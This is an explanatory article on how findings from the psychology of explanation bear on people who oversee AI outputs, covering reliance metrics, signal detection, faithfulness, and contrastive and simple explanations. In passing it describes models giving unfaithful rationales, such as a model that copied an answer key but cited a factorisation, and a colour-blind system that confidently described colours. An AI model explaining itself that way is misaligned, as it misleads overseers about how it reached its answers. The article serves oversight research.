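# What the psychology of explanation implies for explanations given to people who oversee AI

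## What an overseer needs from an explanation

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does, judge whether it is acceptable and step in when it is not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and measures its success by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of the harm the system does. These people, called overseers here, often get an explanation along with the output they have to judge. Psychologists have long studied how people judge explanations and what they take away from them, mostly without AI involved. Whether those findings apply to overseers depends on what an overseer needs an explanation for.

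Overseers do very different jobs. Raters score or compare a model's answers, and developers use these judgments to train the model further. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that the main training methods depend on such judgments, so a model can learn a rater's mistakes. Code reviewers decide whether a coding agent's changes may go into a product. Radiologists read scans alongside the software's findings. Other people approve or stop the plans of AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending e-mail or editing files. Gaube and colleagues also count people who are less directly involved in individual cases, such as developers who watch for a slow decline in performance and compliance officers who can order retraining.

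The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the EU AI Act's human oversight rule, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

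The EU's data protection supervisor warned that adding a human to an automated decision does not in itself lead to better outcomes (EDPS, 2025). The person also needs a basis for judging the decision, and explanations are one thing that might provide it.

### Explanations from the system and about it

AI systems write much of what overseers read. A rationale gives reasons for an answer, usually after the model has settled on it. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. A critique points out faults in an output and often comes from a second model. An agent's report is its account of what it did.

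Other explanations describe the system from outside. A feature attribution shows which parts of the input most influenced the output, for instance by colouring the words of a review or a region of a scan. An even simpler explanation states the system's accuracy, for example that it got 80% of past cases right.

The source of an explanation matters because text from the system can contain the same error as its answer. If a model misreads a clause in a contract, its rationale will probably rest on the same misreading and be just as fluent as a correct one. A feature attribution or an accuracy figure comes from a calculation or a test, so fluent writing can't make it look better than it is, but the overseer may learn very little from it about the case at hand. Gaube and colleagues treat explanations as one cue among several, alongside logs, uncertainty estimates and alerts. The overseer has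 to have the cue, notice it and interpret it correctly, and oversight can fail at any of these steps.

Overseers also want something different from explanations than other readers do. A student who asks why the seasons change can usually assume that the textbook is right, so the explanation has worked if the student then understands the seasons. A customer who asks why a bank refused a loan may want to know what to change, or may just want a decent answer. An overseer does not yet know whether the output is right and has to find out. An explanation that makes right and wrong answers alike sound more plausible could satisfy the student and the customer but be useless to the overseer, who needs explanations of wrong outputs to differ from explanations of right ones.

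For the same reason, asking overseers whether they liked or understood an explanation is not enough. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, many of which collected ratings of trust, confidence, usefulness or understanding. It concludes that such ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the AI in the right cases, since a person can express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

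### Four outcomes

An AI output is right or wrong, and the overseer accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Nearly every measure in this field counts these outcomes in some way.

The error-catching rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects. In research on AI advice, accepting a wrong output is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance. An overseer who catches 60% of errors therefore over-relies on the other 40%, and the underreliance rate is the same as the false-alarm rate.

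In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. An overseer judges them without help, forgets them, and then judges them again with the model's explanations.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 60 unaided, 72 with explanations | 20 unaided, 8 with explanations |
| 20 wrong answers | 8 unaided, 15 with explanations | 12 unaided, 5 with explanations |

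Unaided, the overseer makes 72 correct judgments (60 acceptances and 12 rejections). With explanations, the total rises to 77, even though the error-catching rate falls from 60% to 25%. Accuracy improves because the overseer now accepts more answers, right or wrong, and most of the answers are right. The false-alarm rate therefore falls from 25% to 10%. Accepting all 100 answers unread would have scored 80 without catching any errors. Shi and colleagues found that average accuracy can hide a loss of this kind in real raters too.

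The explanations spared the overseer 12 needless rejections but led to 7 more missed errors, so they did net harm if a missed error is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a needless rejection (12 divided by 7). It probably isn't when the overseer is checking film recommendations, but it surely is when the overseer is checking an agent's plan to delete a database.

How often people agree with the AI is no better a guide than accuracy. In the example, agreement rises from 68 answers to 87, but you can't tell from those totals that 7 of the 19 extra acceptances were mistakes. Accuracy is still the most common measure. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only 8 underreliance, even though the reviewers had picked studies that measured appropriate reliance in some form. In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay people or crowd workers,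 so the findings may not apply to expert overseers such as radiologists.

Studies also differ in what they count as catching an error. If the only possible answers are yes and no, rejecting the wrong one is the same as giving the right one. With more options, an overseer can reject a wrong answer without being able to give the right one. Suppose the unaided overseer rejects 12 of 20 wrong answers but can supply the right answer for only 7 of them. The error-catching rate is 60% if rejection is enough and 35% if it isn't. Shi and colleagues require the right answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) is more lenient. It counts ignoring a language model's advice as a success as long as following the advice would not have improved the result, even if the participant stuck with one wrong option instead of switching to another.

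*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower measure of overreliance. Participants answer first and then see the AI's advice, and the measure counts only cases where someone switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. It excludes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because agreement cannot show whether the advice had any influence. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of advice, but it leaves out the errors that a person and an AI share, which take effect in practice just as the others do.

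The right count depends on the overseer's job. Someone who reviews an agent's plans can prevent the damage from a bad one by rejecting it, but a clinician who rejects the software's diagnosis still has to find the correct one.

### Sensitivity and threshold

An overseer may catch a smaller share of errors because they have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because they have become more reluctant to reject anything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to the oversight of AI.

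Suppose each answer gives the overseer an impression of wrongness that varies in strength. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. A plot of the impressions by strength shows two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The overseer sets a threshold and rejects every answer whose impression is stronger than that. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and an overseer whose d′ is zero is guessing.

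Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to estimate them, if one assumes that the curves are equally wide. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, give the formulas for people who check AI work:

d′ = z(error-catching rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(error-catching rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

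Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The criterion c locates the threshold: the higher it is, the more evidence of error the overseer demands before rejecting. For the invented overseer:

Unaided: d′ = 0.253 − (−0.674) ≈ 0.93, and c ≈ 0.21

With explanations: d′ = −0.674 − (−1.282) ≈ 0.61, and c ≈ 0.98

The explanations made it harder for the overseer to tell right answers from wrong ones, and also made the overseer less willing to reject answers. An overseer who kept the old sensitivity of 0.93 but rejected only 10% of right answers would still have caught about 7 of the 20 errors. The higher threshold for rejecting therefore accounts for roughly 5 of the 7 lost catches, and the lower sensitivity for roughly 2.

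The distinction matters in practice because a threshold is easy to move, and an instruction to reject when in doubt may be enough. Peh and colleagues also give a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If there are 80 right answers for every 20 wrong ones and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the overseer should reject only when the evidence is at least four times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless rejection, that ratio falls to 0.4, and the overseer should reject on fairly slight suspicion.

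Sensitivity is harder to raise, because the overseer needs evidence that differs between right and wrong outputs. Stated accuracy alone can't provide this, because it is the same for every answer. If 100 answers are all labeled "80% accurate", the label can help the overseer choose a sensible threshold, but it can't show which 20 are wrong.

Real data often look like a shift in people's threshold for accepting advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. With one version of the interface, people followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With another, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.31 and 0.38, so both groups were poor at telling right advice from wrong. They differed mainly in how readily they followed the AI, and both made fewer good decisions than they would have by always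 accepting its advice.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the same theory to ten datasets, on topics ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, and concluded that people cannot tell right advice from wrong well enough. In the four datasets that included conditions with explanations, there was no clear overall pattern in how explanations affected people's ability to tell right advice from wrong or their general readiness to accept advice.

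Any such test has to include both rates. An overseer who rejects everything catches every error, so a test that scores only catches rewards suspicion, as Peh and colleagues note. Small tests also make z harder to calculate. Someone who catches all of five planted errors has a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a catch and one error to the count, giving 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. With so few errors, though, no correction makes the estimate reliable.

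Calibration is the match between an overseer's confidence and how often the overseer is right. A well-calibrated overseer who is 90% confident in each of 50 judgments should get about 45 of them right. Good calibration is useful because an overseer who has doubts can ask for a second opinion, but it does not imply good sensitivity. An overseer who accepts all 100 answers in the example with 80% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated but catches none of the errors.

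### Faithfulness and verifiability

Two properties of explanations come up often in arguments about oversight. Faithfulness is whether the explanation accurately describes what led the model to its output. Verifiability is how easily a reader can use the explanation to check the answer.

An explanation's faithfulness is independent of its verifiability. Suppose someone asks a model whether 391 is prime, and the prompt accidentally includes an answer key. The model copies the key's answer, that 391 is not prime. If its explanation is "391 = 17 × 23", a reader can verify the answer with one multiplication, but the explanation is unfaithful because the model did not reach the answer that way. If its explanation is "the answer key lists 391 as not prime", it is faithful but doesn't help the reader check the arithmetic, since the key might be wrong.

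Which of these an overseer should prefer depends on what they need to decide. The factors are better for deciding whether the answer is right, but the confession is far more useful for deciding whether the model can be trusted on the next problem, when there is no key to copy. However, a reader usually can't tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful. Raees and Papangelis note that explanations may oversimplify or misstate the decision behind an output, whether or not the output is correct.

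Explanations also vary in how easy they are to verify. If a model correctly says that 397 is prime, the reader still has to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 to confirm the answer. A model that wrongly called 397 composite could only offer an incorrect multiplication or none at all, and either would give the reader a reason to reject the answer.

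## Zippers and bicycles: why people feel they understand more than they do

An overseer's judgment that a model's explanation made sense is useful only if people can tell when they understand something, and psychologists have found that they often can't. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do, a tendency they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked mainly about man-made objects such as zippers and can openers, and their studies didn't involve AI. But their participants were judging their own understanding, as overseers do when they report that they understood an explanation.

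### Rating, explaining and rating again

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure, which later researchers have largely kept. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how the item works, then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism. For a zipper, this might be why the teeth hold when someone pulls the two sides apart but separate when the slider passes over them. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again on the same scale.

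People rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. Later researchers used two of the original studies to calculate the drop as 0.49 standard deviations, which is moderate. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating after explaining is lower than about 69% of the initial ratings. Participants found gaps in what they knew, but most did not conclude that they knew nothing.

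General overconfidence could produce a drop like this, so Rozenblit and Keil also asked people about facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. People overestimated their knowledge of these less than their grasp of mechanisms.

Rozenblit and Keil gave several reasons for the difference. Someone who knows roughly what a device does and what sort of process drives it can mistake this outline for detailed knowledge. Visible parts make the mistake easier, because a person looking at a zipper can work out some of the mechanism and may think they already knew it. People also seldom have to explain how things work, so they seldom find out that they can't, whereas someone who can't cook pasta finds out when they try.

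Expertise does not reliably protect against the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which university graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. If specialist overseers are similar, they may be most prone to the illusion on the topics they were hired to judge.

### Drawing a bicycle

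A falling rating shows that people lost confidence, but not how much they knew to begin with. Lawson (2006) measured that knowledge directly in *The science of cycology*. Participants rated their understanding of how bicycles work from 1 to 7, then completed a sketch of a bicycle by adding the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. They were also asked to pick the correct version of each part from four pictures, in case some of them were bad at drawing. Lawson counted only mistakes that would badly impair a real bicycle, such as a frame that joins the two wheels, which would make steering impossible.

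| Participants | Rating before | Rating after | At least one drawing error | At least one picture error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 4.6 | 4.5 | 44% | 40% |
| 94 non-experts, told to think about function | 4.2 | 4.0 | 60% | 55% |
| 68 cycling experts | 5.4 | 5.6 | 9% | 13% |

The most common drawing error was in the chain, which many people ran around both wheels. Most of the non-experts rarely or never cycled, but nearly all of these people had once learned to ride. The second group was told exactly what the test was about but still made more errors, which Lawson attributed mainly to a different mix of men and women. People made some errors even with a real bicycle in front of them.

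In all three groups, people who rated their knowledge higher made fewer errors. The correlations were between −0.35 and −0.43, so the first ratings accounted for only 12% to 18% of the variation in errors. The non-experts' ratings barely changed after the test, even though about half of them had just drawn a bicycle that wouldn't work. Nobody had told them which parts were wrong. An overseer who approves a faulty output is often in the same position, since the fault may be discovered months later or never.

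### Did people misread the question?

Some of the illusion may come from how people interpret the rating question. When asked how well they understand how a stapler works, they may think of stapling paper, which they can do well. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, raised this possibility and found that people gave more accurate ratings when the researchers pointed them to the mechanism.

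Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested the same idea with pictures. They asked 329 students how well they understood how 41 devices work. Half saw each device whole, and half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. Ratings averaged 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones, and 40 of the 41 devices were rated lower when exposed. A second experiment replaced the pictures with true-or-false questions about either mechanisms or uses. Participants weren't told whether their answers were right, and those asked about mechanisms then rated their understanding lower.

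This seems to conflict with the idea that visible parts strengthen the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil found that people gave higher ratings to devices with a larger share of visible parts. But those devices also tend to have fewer parts, as Zemla and Corral point out, so they may really be easier to understand. Comparing two pictures of the same stapler avoids that problem, but it doesn't show that the lower ratings were more accurate, because the first experiment didn't test what the students knew about the devices.

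Misreading the question probably can't explain the whole illusion. Rozenblit and Keil showed participants a detailed explanation of a mechanism before the first rating, so they had been told what kind of understanding the question was about. The illusion also appeared for natural phenomena such as tides and earthquakes, which have no use that people could confuse with a mechanism. It was somewhat larger for devices, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and Rozenblit and Keil concluded that this confusion was a small factor.

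A second worry is that people lower any rating when asked for it twice, or after struggling through a writing task. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013) provides good evidence against this. Participants rated their understanding of public policies, then either explained how a policy would work or listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it, and rated their understanding again. Although both groups wrote something and gave two ratings, only those who had explained how the policy would work lowered theirs significantly.

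The same experiment suggests asking overseers how a change works rather than why they approved it. Someone who approved a coding agent's change can easily list reasons for approving it, perhaps by repeating the agent's own. But to explain how the new code turns an input into an output, they have to connect the steps, and a missing step is hard to overlook. Thinking through a causal explanation also lowers people's ratings of their own understanding, but by less than writing one does. In *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, Wilson and Marsh had participants judge the explanations they had written, and linked the fall in ratings to how complete those explanations seemed. An overseer who reads a model's rationale may never notice the gaps in their own explanation, because the model has already supplied one.

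Gaviria and Corredor tested whether distraction makes the illusion worse, as it might for an overseer with a long queue of cases. They asked 262 students about events in their country's history. Some of the students also had to remember patterns of dots and syllables under time pressure while giving their first ratings. The extra load had no direct effect on the size of the illusion. Whether the events were ones people feel they ought to understand also made no difference, although the same researchers had found such an effect earlier. Follow-up analyses linked the load to worse performance on the memory tasks, and worse performance to a larger illusion. But these analyses were not planned in advance, so they are weak grounds for expecting a lighter workload to give overseers a truer sense of what they understand.

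### Details that add only a feeling of understanding

The people described so far were judging what they already knew, but overseers mostly judge something they have just read. In that situation, people can feel they understand more without having learned anything. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, a study of online teaching, suggests that learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them.

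Irrelevant detail can make people feel they understand more than they do. Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which people read about neuroscience findings alongside either images of brain activity or a bar chart with the same information. Those who saw the brain images rated their understanding higher. In another experiment, people became more confident that they could land a plane safely after watching a video of a pilot landing one, though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

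People also prefer explanations of psychological findings when the explanations include irrelevant neuroscience. To study this, researchers write a good and a bad explanation of the same finding and add brain terminology to some copies. One such finding is the attentional blink. When people watch a rapid series of faces and press a button whenever they see a house, they tend to miss a second house that comes soon after the first. A reasonable explanation is that they are still processing the first house. Naming the brain area active during the task does not explain why they miss the second one, but it makes the explanation sound more scientific.

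*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) lists several illusions of this sort among scientists. One comes from understanding something other than what needs explaining, as when people think they know how memories form because they know the anatomy of the hippocampus, a brain region that memory depends on. Another comes from tautologies that seem insightful because they refer to a lower level of detail. For example, an agent might report that a payment failed "because the transaction handler did not complete the transaction". This only restates the failure in terms of a software component, but a busy reader could easily mistake it for a diagnosis.

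Extra detail can also get in the way of learning. Zemla and Corral cite a study in which people who heard a lecture on how lightning forms remembered less of the explanation when the lecture included interesting asides, such as the number of Americans killed by lightning each year. A long rationale full of true but irrelevant remarks could therefore leave an overseer feeling better informed while making the one step that matters harder to remember.

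### A color-blind system that talks about colors

An overseer's understanding of an AI system includes knowing what it can and can't do. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations help with that. They used visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. Their models also gave a one-sentence explanation. In half of the cases the researchers secretly removed the color from the picture before the model received it, which gave the system one simple defect for participants to discover. Participants always saw the picture in full color.

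For example, one model was asked what season a photograph showed. Given the color version, it answered "summer" because the grass was green and the trees were casting shadows. It answered "fall" for the gray version, because "the trees are green and the grass is dry". It could not have seen any green in that version, so it had apparently guessed the color from seeing trees.

The study had 160 participants. Half saw only answers and half saw answers with explanations, and each person judged 32 cases. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the system could recognize colors, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. The researchers chose cases that the models got right in color and wrong in gray, so every answer to a gray picture was wrong. For those cases, the average ratings across the four combinations of model and picture set were:

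| Rated ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Colors | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| General scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Explanations raised every rating, including the one for colors, by a statistically significant amount. The higher color rating was a mistake because the system had no color information, but a sentence that mentions green trees looks like evidence that the system can detect green. The higher ratings for shapes and materials were not necessarily mistakes, since the defect affected only color.

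The explanations may have helped people single out the defect slightly better, even though they also led people to rate color recognition higher. Without explanations, people rated color recognition about 0.26 points below the average of the other three abilities. With explanations, the gap was about 0.37. Sieker and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that explanations help with diagnosis, especially since people who saw only the answers had also rated color lowest.

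The explanations made a failing system seem less bad, but all the ratings in the table are still low. The study also measured people's opinion of the system, not how many wrong answers they would have accepted. The models are primitive by today's standards. Two of the three use a compressed version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A current model might describe the picture as black and white, which would reveal the defect immediately. If it guessed the colors instead, its guesses would probably be more convincing.

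### Predicting the next answer

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophy paper that draws on Keil's experiments, argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding. Lawson's correlations give a rough idea of the size of the mismatch. An overseer's statement that an explanation was clear is weak evidence that they understood it, and it isn't enough to show that they could spot a bad output.

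A better check is to have the overseer predict what the system will do next. The overseer has to commit to the prediction before seeing the result, and the prediction can turn out wrong. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and methods before they collect the data. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration as a way for scientists to expose illusions about their own explanations.

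However, as with judgments of outputs, predictions should be scored by the share of failures the overseer foresaw and the share of false alarms, rather than by overall accuracy.

The choice of test cases matters too. Suppose one overseer believes that the system in the color experiment can see colors, and another believes that it guesses them from context. If they are shown a photograph of a healthy lawn and asked how the system will label the color of the grass, both will predict "green", and both will probably be right. If the lawn has turned brown in a drought, the first overseer will predict "brown" and the second "green", and the system's answer will show which of them has the better idea of how it works.

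Someone can make a run of correct predictions without knowing the cause. Shiffrin and colleagues warn that a model that predicts well can create an illusion of understanding, and give an example from the 1690s. Isaac Newton was asked which of three dice outcomes was most likely, and calculated the right answer. He also gave a verbal explanation, but the same reasoning would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Anyone who checked only the original answer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. An overseer's predictions are therefore more informative when the test cases vary, especially if they include some where the system's stated reasons, if true, would lead to a different answer.

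Sieker and colleagues collected ratings rather than predictions, so their results can't show how well their participants would have predicted the system's behavior. Prediction is also only part of an overseer's job. An overseer who has worked out that the system guesses colors knows to distrust its answers about color, but many of those guesses will be correct, and the overseer still has to look at each picture to find the wrong ones.

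## Illnesses and exercise plans: why people ask "why this rather than that?"

An overseer with many outputs to check needs explanations that show where to look. How well an explanation does that depends on the question it answers. When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than some particular alternative. Philosophers call that alternative the foil, and an answer that explains why the event happened instead of the foil is a contrastive explanation.

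Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A farmer might blame the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization might blame the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because they are comparing the famine with different cases. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than last year, when it rained. It doesn't explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not. The lack of stored food explains that, if the other country had stores.

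Lipton's rule for such cases, the difference condition, is to name a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the comparison case. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains the difference only if Jones didn't have it too. If both had it, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it doesn't explain why only Smith developed the condition.

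*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) reached a similar view from psychology. It treats an explanation as part of a conversation, so an explanation should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. For example, faulty seals are a good explanation of why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, because most shuttles didn't have them. The explosion also required oxygen in the air, but citing oxygen is useless because other shuttles launched safely through the same air.

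People who ask why something happened seldom state the foil, the alternative they have in mind, so whoever answers has to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg had people read short stories and decide which foil someone asking a why-question had in mind. The best predictor of their choice was what they thought could have happened instead once they knew the outcome, and what they would have expected beforehand was a weaker predictor. In language models that did the same task, the link between these expectations and the chosen foil was inconsistent, so a model may answer a different question from the one its overseer meant.

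### True reasons that miss the error

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this research to the attention of people who build AI systems. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and drew four main conclusions, the first of which is that people want contrastive explanations.

People also want only a selection of the causes. Miller cites a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash that contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. People asked to explain such a crash mention only a few causes, and tend to choose unusual, intentional or recent ones. Explanations are also social, in that a good explainer takes account of what the listener already knows. Finally, people find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and a statistical pattern rarely satisfies them unless its cause is explained too.

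Miller's example shows why the foil matters to an overseer. He imagines a system that identifies small creatures in photographs using a few features. In his simplified table, beetles and flies have six legs and spiders have eight, while beetles have two eyes and flies have five. If the system labels a picture "beetle" and gives six legs as the reason, it has explained why the label isn't "spider". But if the picture shows a fly, that reason is true but doesn't help, because flies also have six legs. An overseer who asks "why a beetle rather than a fly?" will look at the eyes and may find the mistake.

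Miller was writing about everyday explanations between people, and some of their purposes don't suit oversight. He suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get someone to act in a positive way. An overseer deciding whether to trust an AI's output needs protection from that kind of explanation.

Some why-questions probably have no foil. Miller cites two philosophers who think that people sometimes ask out of curiosity and want an unbroken chain of causes. An engineer reconstructing an accident may want the same. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compared six styles of explanation in scenarios such as a refused loan, and found that contrastive explanations were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand. Preferences varied with the person and the situation. But participants were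 rating explanations of imagined decisions about their own lives, and the study did not test whether the explanations helped them catch errors.

### One disease or two

Even when the foil is clear, several explanations may fit the facts. People often choose the simplest, and Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, measured how much evidence it takes for them to choose a more complex one.

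Lombrozo asked students to act as doctors on an alien planet. An alien called Treda has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, a second causes only the soreness, and a third causes only the spots. The students chose the explanation they found most satisfying for Treda's symptoms. When she gave them no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease that causes both.

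That is a sensible choice if all three diseases are equally common. So in her second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 of them, or one in 15. The numbers for the other two varied, and each student saw only one version. To find the chance that an alien had both of these, a student had to multiply the two diseases' shares of the population. For example, if 268 aliens have one disease and 280 have the other, the chance of having both is 268/750 × 280/750, or about 13%, which is twice the chance of having the single disease.

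In a third experiment, 108 students saw the aliens on slides, so they learned how common each disease was without reading any numbers. The table gives the share who chose the single disease in some versions.

| Aliens with each of the two diseases | Chance of both, compared with the single disease | Chose single disease: numbers | Chose single disease: slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | one-fifteenth | 94% | 96% |
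| 195 and 214 | 1.1 times | 89% | 59% |
| 250 and 220 | 1.5 times | 61% | not tested |
| 268 and 280 | 2 times | 67% | 56% |
| 610 and 620 | 10 times | 39% | 41% |

The students paid attention to probability, but they also favored the simpler explanation. From the second experiment, Lombrozo estimated that the students as a group chose as if the odds of the single disease were about four times the actual odds, with a margin of error from 2.3 to 6. Two diseases had to be about four times as likely as one before the students were equally willing to choose either explanation. When having both was twice as likely, the single disease had a one-in-three chance of being right. Multiplying its odds by four raises that chance to two in three, which matches the 67% who chose it. This calculation assumes that the share of students who choose an explanation reflects how likely they think it is. If they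 had all picked the likelier explanation, none would have chosen the single disease in that version.

Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have distorted what students remembered. After seeing the slides, they estimated how common each disease was. The single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely as the single one, students who chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, compared with 8% among the others. When it was ten times as likely, the estimates were 29% and 10%. The second gap was not statistically significant on its own, but the two versions together showed a clear effect. Estimates for the other two diseases showed no such pattern, so these students weren't just bad at estimating. An overseer who accepts a neat diagnosis could also come to remember the evidence as more supportive than it was.

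Giving people the combined probability removed most of the bias. In a fourth experiment, having two diseases was 1.5 times as likely as having one, and Lombrozo told half of the 48 students how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Only 17% of them chose the single disease, compared with 61% in the earlier experiment. The other half didn't get these figures but were asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one. In this group, 46% still chose the single disease, which was not significantly different from 61%. So probabilities can matter a great deal, even if people find causes more satisfying. But they have to be the probabilities of the explanations being compared, because people don't reliably work these out for themselves, though most students in the second experiment knew how to multiply the shares, since 69% solved a similar math problem correctly.

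### When simplicity is a good guide

A preference for fewer causes is reasonable when each cause is rare and they occur independently. If two independent diseases each affect one alien in 15, only one in 225 will have both. Simple theories also have a statistical advantage, because a complicated theory can fit accidents in the data and then predict new cases badly. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* lists several formal arguments that simplicity leads to more accurate conclusions and better predictions.

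A simpler explanation can be less likely than a complex one when the separate causes are common. Suppose two software tests fail after a coding agent changes a program, and the agent blames a single configuration error. If such errors occur in 2% of runs, while each test also fails for unrelated reasons in 30% of runs, two unrelated failures have a 9% chance of occurring together (0.3 × 0.3), which makes them 4.5 times as likely as the configuration error. An overseer who accepts the agent's explanation may change a setting that was already correct.

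Simpler explanations are generally more probable before the data are considered, but they often account for the data less well (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019, *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*). In the alien experiments, both explanations accounted for both symptoms, so the students never had to weigh simplicity against fit. The preference for simplicity also depends on how the causes and effects are related. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference was strongest when one cause or two could explain two independent effects, as in Lombrozo's task. It was modest when one cause or two acting together could explain a single effect, and it reversed under another arrangement of causes.

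### Explaining the difference from a likely human choice

If people want to know why the AI didn't choose what they would have chosen, a system could try to predict their choice and explain the difference. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 628 people recruited online. Participants read descriptions of fictional people and chose the best of seven exercises for each.

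One of the characters, Natalie, is 62, rarely exercises, likes indoor group activities and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. To find the foil, the researchers used a second model, trained on the choices of people who did the task without help. For Natalie, it predicts resistance training. The system then compares the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, using weights learned from an exercise expert's choices, and the language model GPT-4 turns the differences into a short text. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

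Each participant did five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The AI was right in 71% of the tasks, and the researchers chose which ones. The table gives results for the five groups, adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right answers afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% |
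| AI's choice, with reasons for it | 58% | 39% |
| AI's choice compared with a predicted human choice | 58% | 47% |
| AI's choice compared with a random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Own choice first, then AI's choice compared with it | 59% | 43% |

People who saw the AI's choice compared with a predicted choice did significantly better afterwards than those who saw only reasons for the AI's choice. Comparison with a predicted choice also seemed to work better than comparison with a random one, but that difference could easily be due to chance. While people had the AI's help, the type of explanation made little difference to accuracy. They were right 58% of the time with reasons alone and 56% with the comparison to a predicted choice.

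For oversight, the most important result is that contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. Participants became better at choosing exercises on their own, but no better at rejecting the AI's wrong suggestions. Better skills might help an overseer catch errors later, but the experiment didn't test this, because its final five tasks included no AI suggestions.

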